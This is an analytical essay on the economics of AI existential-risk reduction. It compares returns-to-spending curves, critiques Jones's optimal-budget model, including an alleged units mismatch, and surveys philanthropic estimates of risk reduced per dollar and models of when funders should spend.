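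None of this evidence measures risk. The fields in these studies also grew over decades, so their records mix the effects of money and time. Multiplying the safety budget by ten in one year would probably achieve less than the same growth spread over twenty years.

### Three alternative curves

The most flexible replacement is a power law. If *m* is the marginal effect at present spending z₀, then:

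*marginal effect at z = m × (z/z₀)^−η*

Economists call such a curve isoelastic, because a 1% rise in spending lowers the marginal effect by about η% at any level of spending. Returns are logarithmic when η = 1 and constant when η = 0.

Marginal returns follow a power law if the cost-effectiveness of funding opportunities has a Pareto distribution and funders take the best ones first. Suppose the total that funders can spend at cost-effectiveness q or better is proportional to q^−a. After they spend z, the best remaining opportunity has cost-effectiveness proportional to z^(−1/a), so η = 1/a. An analyst can therefore estimate η by asking a grantmaker how much they could spend in total if they halved the minimum cost-effectiveness they accept. If the answer is twice as much, η is 1. If it is about six times as much, η is 0.375, the value that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used in 2021 for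 the charity evaluator GiveWell.

People disagree about η for work on existential risk. According to *Diminishing returns*, a reference entry for the effective altruism community, Michael Dickens argues that the field has no detectable diminishing returns, which would put η near 0. An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, rejects a curve steeper than logarithmic for the organisation's grants, partly because of how returns combine across sub-causes. Presumably, money can move to another sub-cause when one is fully funded. But the uncapped Pareto prior in the previous section implies a steeper curve, with η = 1.17, in which each doubling removes 11% of the remaining risk.

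A second alternative is an exponential approach to a floor:

*risk at z = floor + (present risk − floor) × e^(−(z − z₀)/c)*

Each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, and *c* sets the rate. Jones uses an exponential function of this kind. It suits a programme of independent attempts with equal chances of success, but is less plausible if researchers try their best ideas first.

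For a young field or a project with large start-up costs, an S-curve is more natural:

*share of removable risk removed by z = z^n / (z^n + K^n)*

K is the spending that removes half the risk. If n is greater than 1, each extra dollar at first removes more risk than the one before. The effect of the first dollar is then a bad guide to whether a project deserves funding, and a funder should look at the average return on the full amount the project needs. Ten funders who each give a different project a tenth of what it needs may achieve very little, so they need to coordinate.

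### The curves compared

All the curves below start from the running example, where the next $100 million on top of $3 billion removes 0.057 of the ten removable points. Fitting the curves to these figures gives c = $17.4 billion for the exponential and K = $9.8 billion for an S-curve with n = 2. The table shows how the marginal effect changes as total spending grows, as a percentage of its value at $3 billion.

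| Curve | At $6 billion | At $30 billion | At $300 billion | Points removed between $3 billion and $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, η = 0.375 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 10 |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 10% | 1% | 7.9 |
| Power law, η = 1.17 | 44% | 7% | 0.5% | 5.5 |
| Exponential | 84% | 21% | 0.000004% | 10 |
| S-curve, n = 2 | 126% | 11% | 0.01% | 10 |

Under the power law with η = 0.375, the risk reduction grows without limit, so the analyst has to cut the curve off at about $35 billion, when no removable risk is left. Without the cut-off, the total reduction at $300 billion would be 46 points, which is more than the removable risk, and the marginal effect would still be 18% of its starting value.

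For a grant of $100 million on top of $3 billion, the choice of curve hardly matters, because all five start with the same slope. But if others will raise the total to $30 billion before the deadline, the same grant reduces risk by 0.004 to 0.024 points depending on the curve, a sixfold range. The curves diverge much further at $300 billion.

The exponential curve gives a larger estimate of risk reduction than the logarithmic one for spending up to about $53 billion, and a far smaller estimate for spending well beyond that. An analyst who chooses it for mathematical convenience will therefore tend to favour medium-sized programmes over very large ones.

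Choosing between the curves from data would require measuring the marginal effect at two or more levels of spending, and nobody has measured it at even one. It is better to calculate the result under several curves and average the results. At high spending, the curve whose marginal effect declines most slowly will account for most of the average. With equal weight on the logarithmic and exponential curves, the average marginal effect at $300 billion is 0.5% of the starting value, and practically all of it comes from the logarithmic curve.

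### Cheap thinking and cheap researchers

AI systems now do some research themselves, and developers can get more thinking from them by running them longer or in parallel. The returns to this extra thinking also seem roughly logarithmic by default. Suppose a system generates n proposals and a perfect judge picks the best. If the proposals' quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best one is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 proposals is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. Searching through plans has a similar limit. If each further step multiplies the number of possible plans by ten, ten times as much computing power lets the system look one step further ahead.

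Returns can be better than logarithmic if a few proposals are far better than the rest. If the quality of proposals follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, generating a hundred times as many makes the best one about ten times as good. But the judge has to recognise the best proposal in advance, which is particularly hard in alignment. A system might also do better by refining one proposal for a long time than by starting again, and it will often learn more from an experiment than from further thought.

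Cheap AI labour also changes how much research a dollar buys. Bloom and colleagues convert research budgets into numbers of researchers by dividing by the wages of skilled workers. That conversion fails once part of the workforce is software whose price is falling quickly, so analysts should measure spending by the amount of research it buys.

Suppose AI makes all future safety research ten times cheaper. In the deadline example, the $27 billion that others will spend then buys as much research as $270 billion would have before, and the extra $100 million buys as much as $1 billion would have. Under logarithmic returns, the grant removes 0.0063 points of risk, only slightly more than the 0.0057 it removed before. The baseline risk falls from 8% to 4.2%, because others are more likely to solve the problem without the grant. For the same reason, the grant removes almost no risk under the exponential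 curve. AI makes the grant much more effective only if η is well below 1 and some removable risk remains, or if the funder gets cheap AI labour and others don't.

Whether research becomes ten times cheaper depends on what limits it. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more researchers, and AI could supply them. Fort and colleagues' findings suggest that the constraint may be something else. In AI safety, it might be computing power for experiments, human review, or persuading labs to adopt the results. If AI makes 80% of a project's work ten times cheaper and doesn't change the cost of the rest, the project costs 28% of what it did before, so research becomes 3.6 times cheaper. Even if AI did that 80% for free, research would become only five times cheaper.

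## Economic models of large-scale safety spending

The best-known economic model of AI safety spending, by Jones, is built on the exponential curve in the comparison above. Jones built it because the simple calculation, which values a life at $10 million, leaves out how effectively spending reduces risk. With effectiveness included, the model's optimal US spending is more than 15% of GDP a year for a decade. That figure depends on an assumption about effectiveness for which Jones gives no evidence, and on a mistake in the units.

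### How the model works

The model follows an average American through one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case. The person divides their income during the period between consumption and safety. At the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the danger is over. The chance of extinction is:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)*

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk, x is spending per person and N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending. Spending can remove at most a share φ of the baseline risk, so the risk has a floor of (1 − φ)δ₀, and α sets how quickly the risk approaches that floor.

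Few people have an intuition about α, so Jones instead asks what fraction of the removable risk the country would eliminate by spending an entire year's GDP on safety, and calls this fraction ξ. If the period lasts T years and x is a share of the whole period's GDP, then αN = −T ln(1 − ξ). In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Jones wrote in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP then reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

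Spending a little more means giving up some consumption now in return for a slightly better chance of living out the rest of one's life. At the best budget the two are worth the same:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV*

The left side is the value of one more unit of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more unit of safety spending, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives a more useful version:

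*s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life*

In this version, s is the share of income spent on safety, the elasticity is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and the value of life is a multiple of annual consumption. For a rough answer, Jones guesses that the elasticity is at least 0.01 and the risk is 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying these three numbers gives the share of GDP the country should spend on safety, roughly 1.8%.

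In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1% instead, which also gives 1.8%. The elasticity presumably didn't come from data, since it differs tenfold between versions of the same talk.

The elasticity also depends on how much the country already spends. In Jones's function, it is close to zero when spending is very low, because a 1% increase then adds very little money. With the baseline parameters and a US GDP of $29 trillion, the elasticity is about 0.0001 at $1 billion a year and reaches 0.01 at about $84 billion a year. An analyst who applied 0.01 to a field that spends $1 billion a year would overstate the effect of a 1% increase by a factor of more than eighty.

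### The best budget

Solving the equation numerically gives Jones's results:

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
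| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |

The best budget always rises with φ, because a larger removable risk makes every dollar of safety spending more valuable. It doesn't always rise with ξ, the effectiveness of that spending. When ξ is low, a dollar buys so little safety that people would rather consume it. As ξ increases, more spending becomes worthwhile, but once ξ is very high, a modest budget removes most of the removable risk and further spending adds little safety.

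In Jones's equation, the best budget peaks as ξ varies at the point where the programme removes 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the removable risk. With the other parameters at their baseline values, this happens at a ξ of about 0.47, where the best budget is 15.9% of GDP. The baseline ξ of 0.5 is therefore close to the value that makes the best budget largest, although it looks like a neutral midpoint.

The best budget can also be zero. Jones approximates the condition as:

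*spend nothing if ξT × WTP < 1*

Willingness to pay (WTP) is what people would give, in years of GDP, to eliminate all the removable risk. Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption to account for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes. If half of a 1% risk is removable (φ = 0.5), WTP is 0.6 years of GDP. Some spending is worthwhile if ξ × T × WTP exceeds 1, where ξ is the effectiveness of spending and T is the number of years until the danger comes. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the product is 3. If ξ or φ were five times smaller, it would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. This condition is an approximation. In the exact solution, the best budget falls to zero when ξ drops below about 0.15 or φ below about 0.12.

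Optimal spending can be zero only because the exponential curve starts with a limited slope. Under a logarithmic curve, the first dollars are so productive that some spending would always be worthwhile.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones drew ten million combinations of parameters. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the baseline risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

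With Jones's equations and distributions, the best budget under uncertainty is about 11%, rather than 8.1%. Each run gives the best budget for a government that knows the parameters, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them. It should spend until the benefit of an extra dollar, averaged across all the runs, equals the cost.

### What the first billion buys

Jones assumes that ξ is 0.5 without offering evidence, and everything the model implies about the effect of spending follows from that assumption. The same value was already in a draft from January 2025, and the July slides end with the question of what evidence there is on the effectiveness of mitigation spending.

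The effect of a small programme comes straight from the risk function:

*risk removed per dollar, starting from zero = φδ₀ × −ln(1 − ξ) / GDP*

For $1 billion and a GDP of $29 trillion, this is 0.005 × 0.693 / 29,000, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The first $1 billion therefore lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.000012 percentage points. With the GDP of about $31 trillion implied by Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, the reduction is 0.000011 percentage points. If ξ were 0.2, the reduction would be 0.000004 points, and if it were 0.99, the top of Jones's range, it would be 0.00008 points.

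On Jones's baseline curve, the $17.4 billion in the running example reduces risk by only a tiny amount. Removing 63% of the removable risk would take about $42 trillion, 2,400 times as much. Many people who work on AI safety would probably find this estimate far too pessimistic.

α is hard to estimate because it depends on what $29 trillion of safety work would achieve, and nobody has an intuition for spending on that scale. As a result, "half" sounds like a moderate guess. A range of 0 to 0.99 is also narrower than it sounds. Even at 0.99, spending $100 billion removes only 1.6% of the removable risk, so the range excludes the view that $100 billion would remove a tenth of it. It would be better to ask experts what $10 billion or $100 billion would do and calculate α from their answers.

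Returns also hardly diminish in Jones's baseline. After the country has spent $1 trillion, the next billion still removes about 98% as much risk as the first. The curve's gains are spread over tens of trillions of dollars, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a field at its present size is running out of good projects.

### The mistake in the units

The first $1 billion of spending cuts the risk by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which saves about 41 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, that is worth about $0.4 billion, less than half of what was spent. Each later billion saves slightly less. On these numbers the best budget should be zero, but Jones's equation gives 15.8% of GDP.

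The discrepancy arises because one unit of x is ten years of GDP, but the value of life enters the equation as 180 single years of consumption instead of 18 ten-year periods. Jones's equation therefore includes the safety benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Solving it with 180 reproduces the results in the table, so the mismatch is in the calculations as well as the text.

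In the baseline case, the model's optimal programme is to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, at a cost of about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The programme therefore costs about four times as much as it is worth.

With matching units, T drops out of the zero-spending condition, which becomes roughly ξ × WTP < 1. The best budget is then zero in every case in the table. With the distributions from Jones's simulation, the first dollar returns about 50 cents on average, and the best budget is zero in about 85% of runs instead of 33%.

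Large safety budgets can still be justified. Correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the baseline risk by ten, so the best budget is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk, the median answer in the survey of machine learning researchers. Some spending becomes worthwhile once the baseline risk exceeds about 2.4%, and 1% of GDP a year is justified at about 2.6%. Valuing future people also raises the best budget. Jones considers counting one future generation of the same size as the present one, which roughly triples the value of survival. The best budget is then 2.7% of GDP even at a 1% risk (Jones's figure is 29.5%).

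The calculations above use the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, and Gilson still reports a mean of just over 8% and zero spending in about a third of the runs. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) said that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. With his baseline parameters, $100 billion saves American lives worth about $41 billion. With the survey's baseline risk of 5%, it saves about $200 billion worth, so his claim holds only if one accepts the survey's figure over his own.

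### Asteroids and free riders

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the value of a statistical life can predict what governments will pay. Jones supports the large budgets by pointing out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Chevalier replies that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. But if AI might kill everyone, a country that pays for safety also protects all the others.

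Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer comparison. She puts the annual risk of an asteroid impact that would be fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. She guesses that NASA's planetary defence work, which included a successful deflection test in 2022, has halved that risk. Over ten years that is a reduction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 4,100 expected American deaths averted. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the country paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

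This is evidence about willingness to pay, which is a separate matter from how well the money works. A low price per life could just mean that asteroid defence was a bargain. But the same figures also give a rate of risk reduction, about 0.0004 percentage points per $1 billion. That is more than thirty times what Jones assumes for AI, even though the AI risk in Jones's model is hundreds of times larger than the asteroid risk. Part of the explanation may be that engineers know what they have to do to an asteroid and can test whether it works. (Even so, the halving is Chevalier's guess.)

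Chevalier also warns that other countries may free ride on American safety spending. If they cut their own budgets by 50 cents for every dollar the United States adds, the risk falls by only half as much as the curve implies. If the United States reduces risk by restricting AI development, rivals may take bigger risks to gain an advantage, which could undo the benefit. Jones's model leaves out both effects because it has only a single representative person.

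### Is safety spending a separate choice?

In the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari 2023), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over Jones's elasticity of 0.01. (The year on the title slide must be a mistake, since the slides discuss the 2025 paper.) Lashkari compares Jones's rough method, which uses that elasticity and gives spending of about $1,000 per person, with the full model, which gives about 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Most of the gap comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the full model's optimum.

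Lashkari's other main objection is that safety spending may not be a separate choice from AI development. In Jones's model, the country takes AI progress as given and chooses how much to spend on safety. But most proposed safety measures would also affect how AI develops. Total AI investment in the United States was about 1% of GDP when Lashkari wrote, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been about sixteen times as large. A programme of that size would hire the industry's researchers and use its chips, which would surely slow AI development. An analyst who attributed the whole reduction in risk to safety research would therefore be crediting it with part of the effect of the slowdown.

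*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this competition for chips. A lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Extra safety research delays new capabilities only if its chips come from capability research rather than from serving customers. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the lab for longer to the dangers of its existing models.

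In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Taking chips from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received before AI surpasses top human experts. Gan also tested rules that could slow capability research as well, and the best of these did less than one percentage point better. Treating safety spending and the pace of development as separate choices therefore does little harm in this scenario, though it matters more with larger budgets. Gan took the scenario's risk figures from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the 24-point reduction, like Jones's ξ, is not a measurement.

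Lashkari also suggests allowing for ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A cautious planner might choose the budget that does best under the worst risk function they consider plausible. This can favour heavy safety spending if the worst case is a high baseline risk that money can reduce, or little to no spending if money can't reduce it.

### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

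Shulman and Thornley estimate the effect of a package of measures on pandemics, nuclear war and AI without using a returns curve. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

Shulman and Thornley support the lower figure with a thought experiment. They consider a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. This makes the claim easier to think about, but it isn't evidence, because a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk means the same thing as one world in a thousand. Their estimate is a judgment, as Jones's is, but about a list of specific projects with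 a budget.

Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that a $400 billion safety package would reduce catastrophe risk by 0.1 percentage points. Valuing each life at $7 million and using a high discount rate of 7%, they calculate that this reduction is worth at least $646 billion to Americans. On those assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points. With a more typical value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 points. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would reduce risk by only 0.005 points, which is below both thresholds.

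| Estimate | Spending | Risk reduction, percentage points | Points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, AI, baseline | First $1 billion | 0.000012 | 0.000012 |
| Shulman and Thornley, three risks, cautious | $400 billion | 0.1 | 0.00025 |
| Chevalier, asteroids | $3 billion | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| Shulman and Thornley, three risks, better estimate | $400 billion | 0.5 | 0.00125 |

The comparison with Jones is loose because AI is a small part of Shulman and Thornley's package. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. About $300 billion is for preventing pandemics, including $122 billion for a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens.

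They don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from the AI work. If the AI work's share of the reduction matches its share of the cost, it removes about 0.0003 points per $1 billion. If its share of the reduction instead matches AI's share of the total risk in Ord's figures, a little over half, it removes about 0.006 points per $1 billion, almost 500 times Jones's figure.

The case for the pandemic measures also doesn't depend entirely on preventing the worst pandemics. A pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and Shulman and Thornley argue that their measures would pay for themselves by cutting the annual risk of one from 1% to 0.8%, even if they had no effect on anything worse. The benefit of the AI measures can't be estimated this way because there is no comparable record of smaller AI disasters.

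Shulman and Thornley also expect returns to diminish steeply, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more. The same would be true of AI measures that each block a different step towards a catastrophe, so adding up separate estimates of their effects would overstate how much they reduce risk together.

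## Estimates of risk reduced per philanthropic dollar

The programmes in the last section would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but a charitable funder usually decides on grants of a few million. Several researchers have estimated how much risk such grants remove per dollar. Most of their estimates are hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher than Jones's.

### Dividing the field's results by its cost

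The quicker, top-down method is to guess how much the whole field of AI safety has lowered the risk and divide that by what the field has cost. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) uses this method. The essay was written for SoGive, a group that advises donors, several years before it was published. It assumes that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that the community has 300 to 10,000 members, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked in the field for 3 to 7 years.

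At the geometric midpoint of each range, about 1,700 people have cost about $800 million and reduced risk by 0.14 percentage points, or roughly 0.17 points per $1 billion. NunoSempere's simulation, which draws from the full ranges, has a median of 0.37 points per $1 billion. Its results range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each 0.01 points.

With a range this wide, the choice of average matters a lot. In the same simulation, the mean cost of removing 0.01 points is about $94 billion, but the mean effect of $1 million is 0.00136 points, or $7.4 million per 0.01 points. Cases where the community achieved almost nothing dominate the first average, and cases where it achieved a lot dominate the second, so the two differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A funder with a fixed sum to spend wants the largest expected reduction in risk, and should therefore average the effect per dollar.

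The method also estimates the average effect of past spending, but a funder needs the marginal effect. If returns were logarithmic as total spending grew from $10 million to $800 million, the last dollar removed a bit less than a quarter as much risk as the average dollar. That would lower the estimate from 0.17 points per $1 billion to about 0.04.

NunoSempere prefers this method because a whole community's effect is large enough to have intuitions about, while a single researcher's is too small. But the 2-point upper limit is still a guess, and SoGive's editors suspected that the true reduction could be higher.

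The method also applies to future spending. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* starts from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. The essay assumes that the spending lasts 30 years and that the 1% is a relative cut to Ord's 10% risk estimate. Then $3 billion reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.033 points per $1 billion. If 80,000 Hours meant one percentage point, the reduction per dollar is ten times larger.

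### Building up from a researcher or a grant

The bottom-up method starts from one extra researcher. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, calculate:

*risk removed per dollar = AI risk × share averted by doubling the work ÷ researchers × 1.4 × researchers eventually added ÷ cost of a career*

They expect about 500 safety researchers by the time risky systems arrive, and guess that doubling the work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios. Each of the 500 additional researchers would then avert 0.006% of them on average. The first would avert about 1.4 times that average, because returns are logarithmic. They also guess that hiring one researcher now eventually adds 2.3 researchers to the field, and that a researcher's career costs $6 million.

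Their inputs for AI risk average about 5.4%. Multiplying this average by their other inputs gives a risk reduction of about 0.001 percentage points per career, or 0.18 points per $1 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues use full distributions instead of averages and get a range of 2×10⁻¹⁴ to 1×10⁻¹¹ per dollar, or 0.002 to 1 percentage point per $1 billion.

The figure of 2.3 makes the result look better than it is, as they acknowledge, because somebody has to pay the other 1.3 researchers. If those researchers also cost $6 million each, the effect falls from 0.18 to 0.08 points per $1 billion. The 3% figure for doubling the work is even less reliable. Their range for it runs from 0.1% to 10%, and no data support it.

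Denkenberger and colleagues made this estimate to compare AI safety with resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, that could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. In one version of the model, the 100-millionth dollar spent on these foods has about an 85% chance of doing more good than a marginal dollar spent on AI safety. In another version, the chance is about 94%. For the next dollar spent on these foods, the chance is 98% or 99%, depending on the version.

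Much of this advantage comes from logarithmic returns, because work on resilient foods had received less than $1 million, while the model evaluates AI safety at $3 billion in spending. The first version also relies on a survey that only 8 of 32 researchers answered, including two of the paper's authors. A companion study, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), found a closer result, with a 50% to 88% probability that $40 million spent on planning for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than AI safety.

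A funder can estimate a specific project's effect by tracing the steps from the research to its use. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a grant for a handheld device that detects lead in paint. The staff gave the project a 50% chance of establishing the device as a reference method. They assumed that countries with 20% of the lead burden would then adopt it, that paint causes 5% of the burden, and that adoption would remove 32% of the burden from paint in those countries. Multiplying these figures gives an expected reduction of 0.16% in the total lead burden.

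Open Philanthropy also assumes that its research grants bring a technology forward, usually by two to seven years, because somebody would have developed it eventually. For AI safety, bringing a technique forward only helps if dangerous AI arrives in the years gained. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a $10 million grant would produce a way of detecting deceptive models in 2028 instead of 2030, and there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI first arrives between those dates. The project has a 10% chance of working, developers have a 50% chance of using the result, and using it would remove 1% of a 10% risk. The grant then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. If each of the first four percentages is twice its true value, the true effect is sixteen times smaller.

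### How large the field is

Both methods depend on the size of the field, and the published estimates of it are out of date. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer estimated in 2022 that funders had spent about $365 million, including about $198 million on research and $167 million on gaining influence over how AI is developed. They counted $243.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and guessed that this was two thirds of the total. In the same year, 80,000 Hours put the number of full-time workers at 100 to 800.

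Labs now pay for much more of this work themselves. If each of the 100 or more people Anthropic is reassigning costs $1 million a year, together they cost at least $100 million a year, more than a quarter of what funders had spent in total by 2022. Replacing the 500 researchers in the bottom-up formula with 5,000 cuts the estimated effect per researcher to a tenth. The top-down figure also changes, but whether it rises or falls depends on what the new people have achieved.

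### What a cost-effectiveness bar measures

Funders often use a bar, the smallest risk reduction per dollar they will accept. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, Linch Zhang asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. A funder can use the answer to rule out whole causes. For example, Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, so even eliminating it would be worth only 1% of what funders would pay for a 0.01-point reduction.

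Zhang's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion. SoGive's *What does good look like for longtermism* collects this and other answers, and finds a median of $100 million for the low figures, $1 billion for the central figures and $5.17 billion for the high figures. Vasco Grilo's similar collection has a median risk reduction of 2.17×10⁻¹³ per dollar, which is 0.022 percentage points per $1 billion, or about $460 million for 0.01 points.

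People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. NunoSempere distinguishes between what averting the risk is worth, what would match the best global health charities, and what the best available projects cost. At Jones's $10 million per life, removing 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk is worth $340 billion to Americans. Saving the same fraction of the world's 8 billion people through health charities, at about $5,000 per life, would cost $4 billion. NunoSempere would pay $6,000 for good headphones if there were no alternative, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a funder choosing between AI safety grants should demand much more risk reduction per dollar than either figure implies if better projects are available.

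The same essay derives a lower and an upper limit for the cost of reducing existential risk. The lower limit assumes that the risk is 7% to 30% and that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion to eliminate it, which works out to an average of about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points. NunoSempere would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. The upper limit assumes a worldwide project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes a 100% risk. This comes to about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points, and NunoSempere would reject anything more expensive.

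A bar therefore doesn't show that any project meets it. The collected bars aren't independent either. Zhang called the range "very not robust" and worried that others would build on it. Thomas Kwa did work backwards from it to price other projects, and another respondent admitted to writing down the answer first.

The table converts the main figures into percentage points per $1 billion.

| Source | What the figure is | Points per $1 billion |
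|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | Effect of the first $1 billion | 0.000012 |
| *What does good look like for longtermism* | Median bars | 0.002 to 0.1 |
| Grilo's collection | Median bar | 0.022 |
| 80,000 Hours, read as a relative cut | Effect, top-down | 0.033 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | Effect, bottom-up | 0.002 to 1 |
| NunoSempere | Effect, top-down | 0.008 to 5.6 |

Conversions like these are easy to get wrong. NunoSempere reports that the research group Rethink Priorities assumes by default that spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 percentage points. If the 0.6% also means percentage points, the correct figure is $133 million to $333 million, about 80 times as much.

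### Why the bar is so far above Jones's estimate

Grilo's median bar is about 1,800 times the effect of the first $1 billion in Jones's baseline. This is partly because a bar describes the projects a funder hopes to find, while Jones models spending by a whole country. But the shape of the returns curve can explain most of the gap.

On Jones's exponential curve, spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point, with each dollar contributing almost equally. If returns were instead logarithmic, with $3 billion already spent by the field and the same total reduction from the next $29 trillion, the first $1 billion of that new spending would reduce risk by 0.0078 percentage points, about 650 times as much as on Jones's curve. A baseline risk of 3% instead of 1% would close the rest of the gap.

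Someone can therefore accept Jones's guess about a year's GDP and still think a small grant is hundreds of times more effective than the model implies. The disagreement is mostly about whether a few cheap projects are far better than the rest, and whether funders can find them.

### When to spend

A figure per dollar also depends on when the funder spends the dollar. Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice in 2022 for a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. Money that the funder doesn't spend earns a return, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Spending builds up a stock of research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled people, and a stock of influence over AI developers. With their central guesses, the stocks change as follows:

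*yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research*

*yearly change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence*

The small exponents mean that returns diminish quickly within a year. Doubling research spending produces only 23% more new research, so it is wasteful to spend everything at once. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years if the funder stops paying for it. It also becomes more expensive as companies and governments compete for it, which the factor *c* represents. The central guess is that *c* eventually falls to a fiftieth of its 2015 value.

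The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness. The chance that advanced AI goes well rises along an S-curve with the level of preparedness when it arrives. Cook and Corlouer weight this chance by the probability of arrival in each year, discount it by 2% a year for other disasters, and search for the spending schedule that maximises the total.

The best schedules spent between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year during the 2020s, compared with the community's actual rate of at most 3%. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best rate was about 25% when success was easy and 35% when it was hard. With a median date of 2050, it was about 15% when success was easy and about 5% when it was hard. In that last case, the funder did better by saving until it could afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

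The table shows how much each best schedule improves on spending 2% of capital a year on research and 2% on influence.

| Median arrival of advanced AI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 2050 | 12% | 12% | 2% |

These are relative gains. If the chance of success is 20%, a gain of 15% adds three percentage points.

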